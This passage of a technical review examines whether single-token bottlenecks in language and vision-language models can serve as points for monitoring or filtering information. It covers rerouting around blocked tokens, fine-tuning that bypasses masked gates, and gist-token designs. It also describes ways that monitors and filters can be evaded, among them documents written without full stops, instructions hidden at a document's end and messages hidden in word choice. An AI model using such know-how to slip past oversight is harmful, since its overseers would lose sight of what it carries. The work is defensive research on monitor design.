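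It is less clear why the effect of a one-token edit lasts. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the edited state or the generated text carries it forward. In their refusal example, the edited model begins with "Sorry" and continues to refuse without further intervention. The edit may have only chosen the first word, after which the model followed its own text. Forcing the unedited model to start with "Sorry", and the edited one to start with "Sure", would help separate the two explanations. The formatting tasks are harder to explain by the first word alone, since the final answer comes only after a stretch of reasoning.

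Results on rhymes suggest that modes may last better than specific content. For example, Jacopin's newline injections didn't change the rhyme at the end of the line, though they did shorten the lines from 7.4 to 6.1 words on average in one setup with Gemma 2 2B.

As controls, Jacopin also injected ten randomly chosen features into Gemma 2 2B. Each had its greatest effect on its own words when injected at the last prompt token, although the probabilities stayed tiny. Almost any edit has its greatest effect there, so successful steering at the end of a prompt is not evidence of a bottleneck. The end-of-image swap is better evidence in this respect because the words "This animal is a" come between the edited token and the answer.

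### Attention sinks and harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have also used attention sinks to protect models, though without editing tokens at run time. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If that data includes harmful examples, the model can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning to prevent this.

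For each attention head $h$, they find the token $k$ that receives the most attention, usually the first, and compute the average attention $\alpha_h$ that the other tokens give it. They do this for harmful answers and for refusals, and take the difference:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_{\text{harmful}}) - \alpha_h(X_{\text{refusal}}) .$$

The training then minimises

$$f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{H} \sum_{h} \max(0,\, d_h) ,$$

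where $f(w)$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $H$ is the number of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes every head to give the sink no more attention on harmful answers than on refusals.

In the main test, the customer's data were 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. After plain fine-tuning, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of harmful instructions. With the penalty, this fell to 8.9%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 64.7% to 68.5%. The best of six other defences reduced unsafe answers to 14.8%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 27.3% to 11.3%, and accuracy fell by one point. The penalty increased training time from 0.19 to 0.24 hours.

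These are good results, but they don't show that a sink token filters harmful content. The penalty changes the weights of the whole model, and it applies to how much attention the sink gets, not what the sink holds. The effect is a permanent change in the model's general tendencies, which is closer to setting a mode than to filtering.

The explanation for why it works is also weak. Liu and colleagues suggest that heads which attend more to the sink on refusals tend to keep information related to refusal. But if the sink adds almost nothing, as null sinks do, a head that attends to it more takes in less information of any kind. They also report a key experiment inconsistently. In most places they write that switching off the heads with positive $d_h$ makes the model less harmful, but in one passage they write the opposite. The penalty also requires harmful answers and refusals that plain fine-tuning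 doesn't use, so some of the improvement over plain fine-tuning could come from the extra data.

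## Does information find another route when the bottleneck is blocked?

Information often finds another route when the bottleneck is blocked. Some vision-language models answer about as well as before when the answer position can no longer attend to the image, because other tokens already hold the information it needs. Chameleon and Emu3 normally depend on their end-of-image token, but after about 120 training updates they had learned to work largely without it. In each case, researchers blocked the usual path or penalised its use, and none of these experiments shows a model trying to get around a block.

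### Two routes through Qwen3-VL

Salazar and colleagues studied rerouting within a single run of Qwen3-VL-4B, using three tasks. Recognition means naming an object, relations means giving one object's position relative to another, and localization means giving an object's position in the picture. Each task had 400 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and a set of natural images (146 for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localization). The model answered in one word, and the researchers scored whichever valid answer it ranked highest.

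Visual information can reach the answer position directly from the image tokens or through the question tokens. To find out which route normally determines the answer, the researchers ran the model on one picture but replaced the question tokens' states at every layer with those from a run on a different picture, such as the first picture's mirror image. The two routes then carried information that supported different answers.

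The first column of numbers below shows how often the answer followed the question's tokens in this conflict. The other three show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from blocking one connection at all layers and changing nothing else.

| Task and images | Answer follows question's tokens | Block answer position from image | Block question from image | Block answer position from question |
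|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The answer nearly always came from the image tokens in recognition tasks and from the question's tokens in relation tasks. Yet blocking the answer position from attending to the image tokens did not hurt performance on recognition. In localization tasks, the answer came directly from the image tokens for simple shapes but from the question's tokens for natural images, perhaps because the model must first find the object in a cluttered scene. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same pattern.

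Restoration scores from patching one layer at a time differed between relations and recognition. For relations, patching the image tokens worked in the early layers, patching the question's tokens worked in the middle layers, and after that only patching the last token worked. For recognition, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer.

The largest loss in the table is 34.9 points, for relations in natural images when the question's tokens could not attend to the image. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 50.2%, which is still far above the 26.4% that the model scored without an image. We can express what survived as a share of the benefit that the image normally brings:

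$$\text{share kept} = \frac{a_{\text{blocked}} - a_{\text{no image}}}{a_{\text{intact}} - a_{\text{no image}}} = \frac{50.2 - 26.4}{85.1 - 26.4} \approx 0.41 .$$

The same calculation for localization in natural images gives 0.45. The model kept over 40% of the benefit of seeing the picture even when researchers blocked the route it normally used, so a filter on that route would miss much of the information.

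### The copy exists before the block

When the block only removes one of the answer position's inputs, the states of earlier tokens stay exactly the same, because those tokens cannot attend to the answer position. Any information the question's tokens pass on was therefore already in their states without the block. The term "rerouting" misleadingly suggests that the model reacts to the block.

The noise-image experiment supports this, since the question's tokens alone were usually enough for a correct answer. The lowest figure, 81.9%, came from naming objects in photographs, where the answer normally follows the image tokens. It rose to 99.3% when the prompt listed the possible answers.

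In that experiment's synthetic localization task, the model ranked the correct answer first among the four valid ones for every picture. Yet its most likely next word overall was "center" for 399 of 400 pictures, though the shape was always to one side. A tester who looked only at that word would wrongly conclude that the shape's position had been lost. A filter can therefore appear to work in ordinary use and still leave the information available to a user who asks for it differently.

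The last column of the table points to a third route. Blocking the answer position from the question lowered accuracy on natural relations by only 1.5 points. But to determine whether a cup is left or right of a plate, the model needs information from the question about which of the two to locate. The image tokens can't supply this because they come before the question. The only remaining route is through the special tokens that end the user's turn and begin the model's, which Salazar and colleagues never blocked. These tokens must have passed on information about the question, and they could easily have passed on the visual answer too.

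The same gap affects the 41% that survived in relations. The question's tokens could no longer attend to the image but could still attend to the end-of-image marker. Salazar's team blocked one connection at a time, so the results don't show how much information went through that marker, the later special tokens or the direct route. Blocking these routes in combination would separate their contributions and show whether Qwen3-VL has a single-token bottleneck among its special tokens.

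Not every model has another route for every task. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, exactly the score without an image. Stopping the answer position from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only half a point. This is hard to reconcile with the patching results, which suggested that LLaVA, too, recognises objects by the direct route. It also seems at odds with Kim and colleagues' finding, in the same model, that the flow from the image to the question's words hardly matters for naming the object in a photograph. The block may have disrupted how LLaVA processed the question, as well as keeping image information from reaching the question's tokens.

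The main route can also change when nothing is blocked. When the prompt for a recognition task listed the possible answers, patching the question's tokens at several layers started to change the answer. Rewording the question without listing answers did not have this effect. An edit to the question's tokens might therefore steer a multiple-choice answer but have no effect on an open-ended one. Monitoring should be less affected, because the noise experiment showed that those tokens carried the object's identity under both kinds of prompt.

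### Self-repair in text models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had seen this kind of compensation in a text model several years earlier. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed substantially more.

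A second change reduced the loss. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier study of GPT-2 had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found them in a model trained without dropout.

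Later work at a finer scale also found only partial repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B and measured the effect over a million tokens of its training data. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal, but a small, noticeable loss remained.

It was unclear whether the compensating parts switch on when something is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were at work all along. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the scores for "true" and "false". They varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, with $\lambda = 1$ for its normal value, $\lambda = 0$ for no difference between true and false,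 and $\lambda = -1$ for the value that belongs to the opposite answer. At each setting they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct answer:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It opposes the core neurons in the normal model, and this opposition weakens as their signal weakens. A unit that switched on only when the signal disappeared would instead stay flat while the signal weakened, then jump when it was gone.

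A model can seem to repair itself after a neuron is deleted even when no other part has taken over that neuron's job. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the core neuron adds, and everything else adds 3. The total is $4 - 2 + 3 = 5$. Deleting the core neuron also reduces the counterweight's effect to zero, which leaves a score of 3. The score has fallen by 2 instead of 4, so the model seems to have repaired half of the loss.

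The straight line fitted well. Of 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two new ones with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that deleting one contribution can make the others count for more because the model rescales its state before it predicts the next word. This rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect.

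The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task at one answer position. Ahmad's team also chose the units because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Still, the Qwen3-VL results fit the same explanation: the compensating parts were already connected and active, and the block only changed how much they affected the answer.

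Salazar and colleagues describe what happens in vision-language models as a stronger form of self-repair, because accuracy barely fell. But the Chinchilla and Qwen3-VL results aren't directly comparable. The Chinchilla study removed a layer and measured a score, which can fall a good deal before the top answer changes. The Qwen3-VL study blocked a connection between tokens and measured whether the top valid answer was right, so it would not have detected a partial loss of score.

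### When attention moves but information doesn't

Attention can move to another token even when there is little information to move. Fan and colleagues deleted the image tokens that become sinks inside LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model. The attention they had received went to sink tokens in the system prompt, and the average benchmark score stayed at 52.7. The system prompt comes before the image, so its tokens can't hold anything about the image. A researcher who blocks a token and sees attention move elsewhere still has to test whether the new target holds any of the missing information.

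In diffusion language models, attention sinks move even when nobody intervenes. These models start with a noisy or masked version of the text and refine all of it over many steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the main sink in models such as LLaDA drifts towards later positions during generation. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which write from left to right, it stays in place. A token picked for its high attention at one step of a diffusion model may therefore be the wrong one to watch a few steps later. The paper also cites a finding by Rulli and colleagues that masking the strongest sinks in diffusion models causes only minor losses.

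### Fine-tuning with the gate closed

The experiments so far left the models' weights unchanged, but further training can open routes that the original model barely used. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 while a mask stopped the text from attending to the end-of-image token. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both models without the mask. They trained each model on 15,000 examples, half from VQAv2 and half from a set of visual instructions. Training used each example once, in batches of 128, for about 117 updates. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

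Each model was tested during training on 2,000 examples from VQAv2 and COCO captioning, with and without access to the end-of-image token. At the start, blocking the token hurt performance as severely as in the original knockout tests. With masked training, performance under the block rose steadily and approached that of the intact model. Performance without the block stayed roughly constant, so the new route did little harm on these tasks. With ordinary training, the gap between blocked and unblocked performance remained.

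The speed of this change is a problem for anyone who wants to use the token as a filter. The new route required no new architecture and little data, because image tokens come before the text and every text token could already attend to them. Training only had to make better use of those connections.

Serra's team suggest masked training to make models more robust, and say it spreads communication over many image tokens. But the curves show only that the models no longer depend on the end-of-image token. The first text token after the image can also attend to the whole image, so it could have become the new bottleneck. Repeating the attention and knockout tests on the fine-tuned models would show whether it has.

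It is also unclear whether the end-of-image token still holds a good summary of the picture after the mask is removed, and whether the text still uses it. If both are true, a monitor on that token would keep working after a filter there had stopped working. Copying in the token's state from another picture, as in the original steering experiment, would show whether the answer still changes to match that picture.

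A developer could produce the same change by accident. Suppose a company erases some content at the end-of-image token and then keeps training the model with the filter on. This is effectively masked fine-tuning. Whenever the erased content would help with a training example, training favours any route that restores it. It would be safer to finish training before adding the filter, and to retest the filter after every later update.

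The ordinary fine-tuning runs are more encouraging for monitoring, because the models kept relying on the token even though another route was open throughout. But the test was mild, with 117 updates on tasks much like the ones the models could already do. Longer training on different data might change more.

### When the architecture changes

Changing a model's design can also move a token's function elsewhere. Fesser and colleagues compared several designs of a large vision transformer, training each from scratch on ImageNet photographs. They counted null sinks, which add almost nothing, and broadcast sinks, which add a shared vector.

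One design used gated attention, which lets a head switch off without a sink. Null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to 0.00, as one would expect, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80, so the gated model had about eleven times as many total sinks. Fesser's team take this to mean that shared computation shifts towards broadcast sinks once heads have a direct way to do nothing. They don't explain why, but one possibility is that a gate can adjust how much of a shared vector each token receives, which makes it less harmful for a head to send nearly all its attention to one token.

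Another approach adds registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, these took over most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the ordinary tokens, so a researcher who looked for a sink at its position in the original model would have found little. Most of the registers' sinks were null and a smaller group were broadcast, so they served the same two functions as before.

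The third design provides a route that belongs to no token at all. At each layer, the model forms a weighted average of all the tokens and adds the result back to each of them:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W x_j , \qquad x_i' = x_i + o_i + \gamma_i\, U g .$$

Here $x_j$ is the state at token $j$ and $o_i$ is the usual attention output. The matrices $W$ and $U$ are learned. The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, and $\gamma_i$, which is between zero and one, controls how much of the shared vector $g$ reaches token $i$.

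Fesser and colleagues first tried this global path on their small broadcast task, where one token's content has to reach all the others. The path was ideal for the task, but the model didn't switch to it. In the second layer, the most attended token still received 0.91 of the attention, the same as without the path.

They then added a penalty to the training loss. For one layer and one input with $n$ tokens, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

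$$\frac{\lVert \bar{o} \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the average of the attention outputs $o_i$. The ratio is one if attention gives every token the same vector, and zero if the outputs average out to nothing. With this penalty, the highest share of attention fell to 0.06 in both layers, and the error hardly changed (0.144 against 0.140).

Interventions confirmed that the information had moved. Switching off attention now had little effect, while deleting $g$ removed the shared content from the output. Replacing $g$ with its value from another input shifted the output towards that input's content, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the ideal shift. A filter that erased the most attended token's value vectors would therefore have had almost no effect after the penalty, even though it would have worked before.

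The same path and penalty gave mixed results in the full-size vision transformer. The table shows broadcast sinks per image, ImageNet accuracy, and a score for labelling regions of photographs in the VOC12 dataset.

| Design | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy | VOC12 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gating | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Global path with penalty | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
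| Gating and global path with penalty | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

Adding the global path and penalty to the gated model removed 86% of its broadcast sinks and left 0.03 null sinks per image. Adding them without gating reduced broadcast sinks the most, but the model did worse on both tests.

These counts come from one training run per design. The models are also vision transformers, in which a delimiter has no special position and broadcast sinks seem to add roughly the same vector for every image. So the experiments show that a computation can move elsewhere, but they show input-specific information moving with it only in the small broadcast task.

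### Pressure, and the case for passive reading

In the fine-tuning experiments and the small broadcast task, information moved to another route only after a mask made the old one useless or a penalty increased the loss for using it. We would expect this from gradient descent, which strengthens whatever reduces the loss, even if the model has no goal of avoiding a block.

Showing that a model seeks out other routes would take different evidence, such as information leaving a token after the model learns that the token is monitored, even though training never rewarded the move. None of the studies here tested for this. They also don't rule it out, because the models were mostly small and had no incentive to hide information.

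A spare copy of the information defeats a filter even if the copy exists by chance, as the one in Qwen3-VL's question tokens presumably does. A developer who tests a filter has to block combinations of routes, include questions that restrict the possible answers, and repeat the test after fine-tuning or a change of design.

A monitor that only reads a token's state doesn't change the computation, so it can't cause information to take another route within a run. It also doesn't train the model to move the information, as long as developers keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. Training a model against a monitor that reads its activations can change the activations without changing the behaviour.

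Passive monitors still need checking because prompt formats, later training and new model designs can change where information goes, even if nobody intended to affect the monitor. A developer could run a fixed set of labelled examples after each update and compare the single-token monitor with one that reads all tokens. If only the single-token monitor gets worse, the information has probably moved elsewhere or taken a form that the old probe can't read. Retraining the probe at the same token would show which of these happened.

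## Can a bottleneck be built into a model by design?

A developer can build in a bottleneck by putting a special token after a segment and changing the attention mask so that later tokens can attend to that token but not to the segment. All information about the segment then has to reach later tokens through that one position. This strict restriction lowers accuracy on long or detailed text, so most recent designs also let information reach later tokens by other routes. These designs are meant to save memory and computation, not to supervise the model.

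### What the mask guarantees

Suppose a gate D sits between segment A and a later segment B. The mask sets $M_{ij} = -\infty$ for every token $i$ in B and every token $j$ in A, in every head and layer. Tokens before A can stay visible to B, because under a causal mask they can't contain information about A.

Let $X$ be the content of A, $G$ the keys and values at D in all layers, and $W$ all the other text that B can see. Let $Y$ be anything the model computes in B, including its answer. Then

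$$I(X;Y \mid W) \;\le\; I(X;G \mid W) ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another, here for someone who already knows $W$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The proof is short. $G$ and $Y$ together reveal

$$I(X;G,Y \mid W) = I(X;G \mid W) + I(X;Y \mid G,W) .$$

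The last term is zero because the model computes $Y$ from $G$ and $W$ alone, apart from any random sampling. And $Y$ by itself can't reveal more than $G$ and $Y$ together.

If two documents leave the same keys and values at D, the model can't distinguish them when answering any later question. If the best possible reader of $G$ and $W$ could detect a hidden instruction in A only 80% of the time, no computation in B could do better. If a filter erases information from all of $G$ before the model processes B, the model can't recover it later.

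Fine-tuning can't undo a bottleneck enforced by a mask while the mask stays in place. Chameleon and Emu3 learned to work around a blocked token in about 120 updates, but only because information could still take other routes.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that a monitor can read $G$. A compressed file contains everything in the original document, but a person looking at its bytes learns almost nothing, and a linear probe could similarly fail to extract the content of $G$. Further training can also change how the model stores content at the gate, which would break an old probe without opening any new route for information.

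The mask also has to cover every layer, because a single unmasked layer lets every token in B read A directly. Developers often leave the first token of the prompt visible because models use it as an attention sink. That token holds nothing about A, but in a model that tracks distances between tokens, B's distance from it may reveal how long A is. Renumbering the positions in B would fix that. A mask also doesn't help if the model is an agent that can open the document again.

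### Gist tokens and what they cost

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) used this mask to shorten instructions that were typically only 20 tokens long. They put a new "gist" token between an instruction and its input, hid the instruction from everything after the gist token, and fine-tuned the model as usual on about 130,000 examples.

ChatGPT then compared the answers with those of a model that could see the full instruction. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. These are the results for LLaMA-7B.

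| What the model could see of the instruction | Instructions seen in training | New instructions | New instructions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gist token | 48.6% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| One keyword | 34.5% | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| Nothing | 31.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

One gist token was nearly as good as the whole instruction, and using up to ten made little difference or did slightly worse.

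Longer texts are much harder to compress. In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025), Petrov, Sandler and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about passages that averaged between 163 and 3,475 tokens, depending on the dataset. The model did noticeably worse with gisting than with the full context, even when it had one gist token for every passage token. On two of the five question-answering datasets, it did about as badly as it would have without the passage. Lack of space can't explain this, since the model only had to copy each token's state to a gist token.

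Petrov and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is a one-layer delay. In an ordinary model, a question token at layer $i+1$ reads what the passage's tokens produced at layer $i$. With a gate, the gist token reads that output at layer $i+1$, and the question tokens can't read the gist token's version until layer $i+2$. The second cause is that the same weights have to learn both to compress the passage and to answer questions about it. The third is that the model has no guidance on which part of the passage each gist token should focus on.

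Averaging the states of neighbouring tokens gave roughly half the error rate of gisting on three of the datasets. Petrov and colleagues recommend a method that removes the delay, uses separate weights for compression and spreads the gist tokens evenly through the passage. It therefore relies on many gates, each handling a small part of the passage, rather than on a single token that carries a whole document.

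Putting a strict bottleneck after every sentence shows more clearly what information is lost. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025) retrained Llama-3.2-3B on about 4 billion tokens, with one to eight gist tokens after each sentence. Ordinary tokens could attend only to tokens in their own sentence and to earlier gist tokens.

| Gist tokens per sentence | Recall of details | Learning from examples in the prompt | Questions on long texts | MMLU (general knowledge) |
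|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100.0 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 28.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 67.4 | 31.8 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 69.6 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 95.0 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 39.9 |

With one gist token per sentence, the model lost almost all ability to recall specific details. With four, it regained most of that ability, at an average compression of about six times. The long-text tests had only 100 samples per task, so small differences in the middle columns mean little. MMLU scores never recovered, and scores on a test of citing sources fell from 30.0 to between 17.6 and 22.4, so Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov seem generous in describing the loss as not significant.

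Their design also lets the text determine where the gates go, which is a bigger weakness for oversight than for efficiency. In one test, adding a full stop after each example's label nearly doubled the score, because without it the model had compressed each label together with the next question. An attacker could exploit this by writing a long passage without full stops. The software would insert no gate, and everything up to the next full stop would count as one sentence with ordinary attention inside it. Trusted software should decide where to put a gate meant for oversight, such as at the end of a retrieved document.

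### Side routes in the efficient designs

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses separators already in the text, such as full stops, commas and newlines. Each token can attend only to the first few tokens of the prompt, all earlier separators and its $n$ nearest neighbours. Because many models already store some content at punctuation, the design works tolerably even without retraining. With $n = 256$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.2% on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 77.3% with full attention, and 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.7%. The model kept less than half of the keys and values.

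When Chen and colleagues dropped the separators and widened the window to 380 tokens, which used about the same memory on GSM8K, the scores fell to 71.4% and 63.4%, so the separators clearly help. But a school mathematics problem and most of the model's working probably fit inside a window of 256 tokens. The separators would then mainly carry information from the worked examples earlier in the prompt, and the test wouldn't measure how well they carry the problem itself.

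When a 160-million-parameter model was trained from scratch, a smaller window lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage. It got 33.3% right with full attention and 29.0% with SepLLM's mask and $n = 64$. Accuracy rose to 33.2% when the window was doubled, and to 32.8% when the window stayed at 64 but the first and last layers had full attention. Both changes recover most of the lost accuracy by letting more information bypass the separators.

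Even the smaller window leaks a good deal. At each layer a token can read from neighbours up to $n$ positions back, and those neighbours had already read from theirs at the layer below. Across $L$ layers, information can therefore travel

$$n \times L = 64 \times 32 = 2{,}048$$

positions without passing through a separator, in a model with 32 layers. The Llama-3-8B runs had 32 layers and a window of 256, which gives 8,192 positions. That is a maximum, and a signal relayed through so many tokens may well fade on the way.

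Two shorter leaks are probably more serious. With $n = 64$, the first words of B can read the last words of A in a single layer. The next separator in B can then attend to those words, and every later token can attend to that separator. A filter on A's own separators would therefore miss any information that entered B this way, and that information could spread through the rest of the prompt. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction at the very end of a document.

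Models do seem to rely on nearby text instead of a bottleneck when they can. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2025) examined an earlier kind of gist model that processes text in chunks. Its tokens attended mostly to nearby ordinary tokens rather than to the gist tokens from earlier chunks. Near the end of a chunk, the model could predict about as well from local text alone as with full attention.

Their own design removes the chunks, adds a gist token after every four ordinary tokens and keeps a window of 128 tokens. With this design, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 60.4 on six kinds of long-context task, compared with 61.4 for a full-attention model with the same extra training and 63.9 for the original model. The best earlier gist method averaged 51.8. The loss varied by task, and the score for ranking search results fell from 55.1 in the original model to 45.5.

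In the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), the OneRec Team add a summary token after every eight tokens and let ordinary tokens attend directly to roughly the last thousand tokens. They tried this design in every layer and in a hybrid where a quarter of the layers keep full attention. The table gives scores on RULER, a long-context test, at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Full attention | Summary tokens in every layer | Hybrid |
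|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9B model trained from scratch | 48.8 | 39.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after further training | 65.9 | 66.8 | 71.7 |

The hybrid did best in both cases, but it does not enforce a bottleneck, because any later token can attend to the original text in the full-attention layers.

Much larger models now compress their context too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention that merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. According to *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), the ratio is 4 to 1 in 21 layers and 128 to 1 in 20 others, and the model also keeps a window of recent tokens. The related *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer version of this attention in 38 of its 40 layers. These aren't single-token bottlenecks, because even at 128 to 1, a 128,000-token document leaves 1,000 entries per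 layer for a monitor to check.

### How much one position can hold

A single position can hold a surprising amount. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions. Later tokens read both a key and a value from each head, so one position offers them

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$$

numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 1,048,576 bits. A token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 entries carries at most about 17 bits, so one position would in principle have room for some 62,000 tokens of text.

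Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* how much text a single input vector can encode. They froze the model, placed a trainable vector in front of a text, and trained the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict each next token correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of tokens correct. The input vector determines every key and value at its position, so a single-token bottleneck can hold at least this much information. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) builds on this result and shows that a frozen model can also produce many correct tokens from learned vectors in one pass, instead of one at a time.

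The limit seems to depend on how surprising the text is, not on its length. For passages from books, the vector removed 4,866 bits of uncertainty on average. For strings of random words, the maximum length fell to 792 tokens, but the vector still removed 4,541 bits. Both are about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector.

The 1,568-token figure is too high for text the model generates by itself, because Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding text at each step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy at that length fell from 99.96% to 40% when the model had to continue from its own output. The few errors in the first measurement tended to be in the first two tokens, and without the correct text to continue from, the model got everything after them wrong. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues then lengthened the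 text one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. Measured this way, the model could reliably write out an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector.

The model could also do little with these vectors besides reconstruct the text. Placing a vector in front of the text it encoded cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 61.9% to 40.8%. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy but destroyed the reconstruction. The late layers gave the vector the most attention but hardly affected either result, so choosing which layers to monitor by attention would have picked the wrong ones.

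One gist token per sentence loses nearly all the details because of how little models currently learn to store in it. Kuratov and colleagues searched for a separate vector for every text, which took up to 20 minutes for the longest ones. But a model has to write its gist tokens in a single pass, with weights that must work for any text. Even the encoder that Qin and Van Durme trained for this purpose needed about one vector for every ten tokens. Better training could let models store much more in each gist token.

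A large gate would help performance but make inspection harder. The more the gate can hold, the less the model loses when the mask hides the original text. But a probe for harmful requests needs only a few bits, and the remaining capacity can carry information that no one thought to look for. The data-processing inequality still holds, but its limit of a million bits rules out almost nothing.

The way the model stores the content may also make it hard to probe. Kuratov and colleagues started from different random vectors and found several solutions for the same text, often about as far apart as solutions for different texts. Points on a straight line between two solutions gave errors. A probe that recognised one solution could therefore easily miss another for the same text. Gist tokens are probably easier to probe, since a trained model always produces the same states for the same input,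 but this still needs testing.

### Making the gate readable

The simplest readable gate is ordinary text. One model reads the segment and writes a summary, and a second model sees only the summary. The inequality applies with the summary in place of $G$, and a person can read everything that passes through. A 50-token summary holds at most about 850 bits, less than a thousandth of what one position in Llama-3.1-8B can hold. The first model could still hide a short message in its choice of words.

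Petrov and colleagues included something like this as a baseline, prompting a language model to shorten each passage and then answer questions from the shortened version. At ten times compression, gisting did about as well as this baseline, so the unreadable gate had no clear advantage. The comparison isn't clean, because the gist model was small and specially trained, while the text baseline needed no training.

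Text does much worse than a gist token when compression is extreme. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, a single keyword from the instruction raised the win rate by only two to four points over no instruction, while a gist token raised it by 17 to 24. The keyword for "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" was "salary", which leaves out most of what the user wanted. A word-frequency formula chose the keywords, and a model might choose better ones, but no single word could convey that request. A readable gate will usually need more than one token.

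Other designs would restrict what information can pass through. A concept bottleneck makes the model fill in named fields, such as "contains a person" or "asks for money", and passes on only those values. This would be easy to monitor, but the model would lose any information that has no field. If the fields held decimals instead of yes-or-no values, the extra digits could also carry other information.

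A gate could instead choose from a fixed list of codes, which limits how much information gets through but doesn't make the codes meaningful. Chameleon's image tokens, for example, are codes that describe only local appearance. Gist tokens, SepLLM's separators and Kwai's summary tokens pass on ordinary vectors and use neither approach.

A natural language autoencoder turns a state into a description and rebuilds the state from it. A developer could also replace the state at the gate with the rebuilt one, so that only what the description contains gets through. But the method describes one state at a time, while later tokens read from the gate at every layer. The developer would have to restrict those tokens to reading from it at a single layer, or write a description for each layer.

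The published tests of gist tokens and their successors measure accuracy, speed and memory. They don't show whether a monitor at the bottleneck can catch harmful content or whether a filter there can remove it. A direct test would put one strict bottleneck after an untrusted document and compare a monitor that reads only the bottleneck with one that reads the whole document. Some of the test documents should be attacks written to look harmless at the bottleneck but still change the model's answer.
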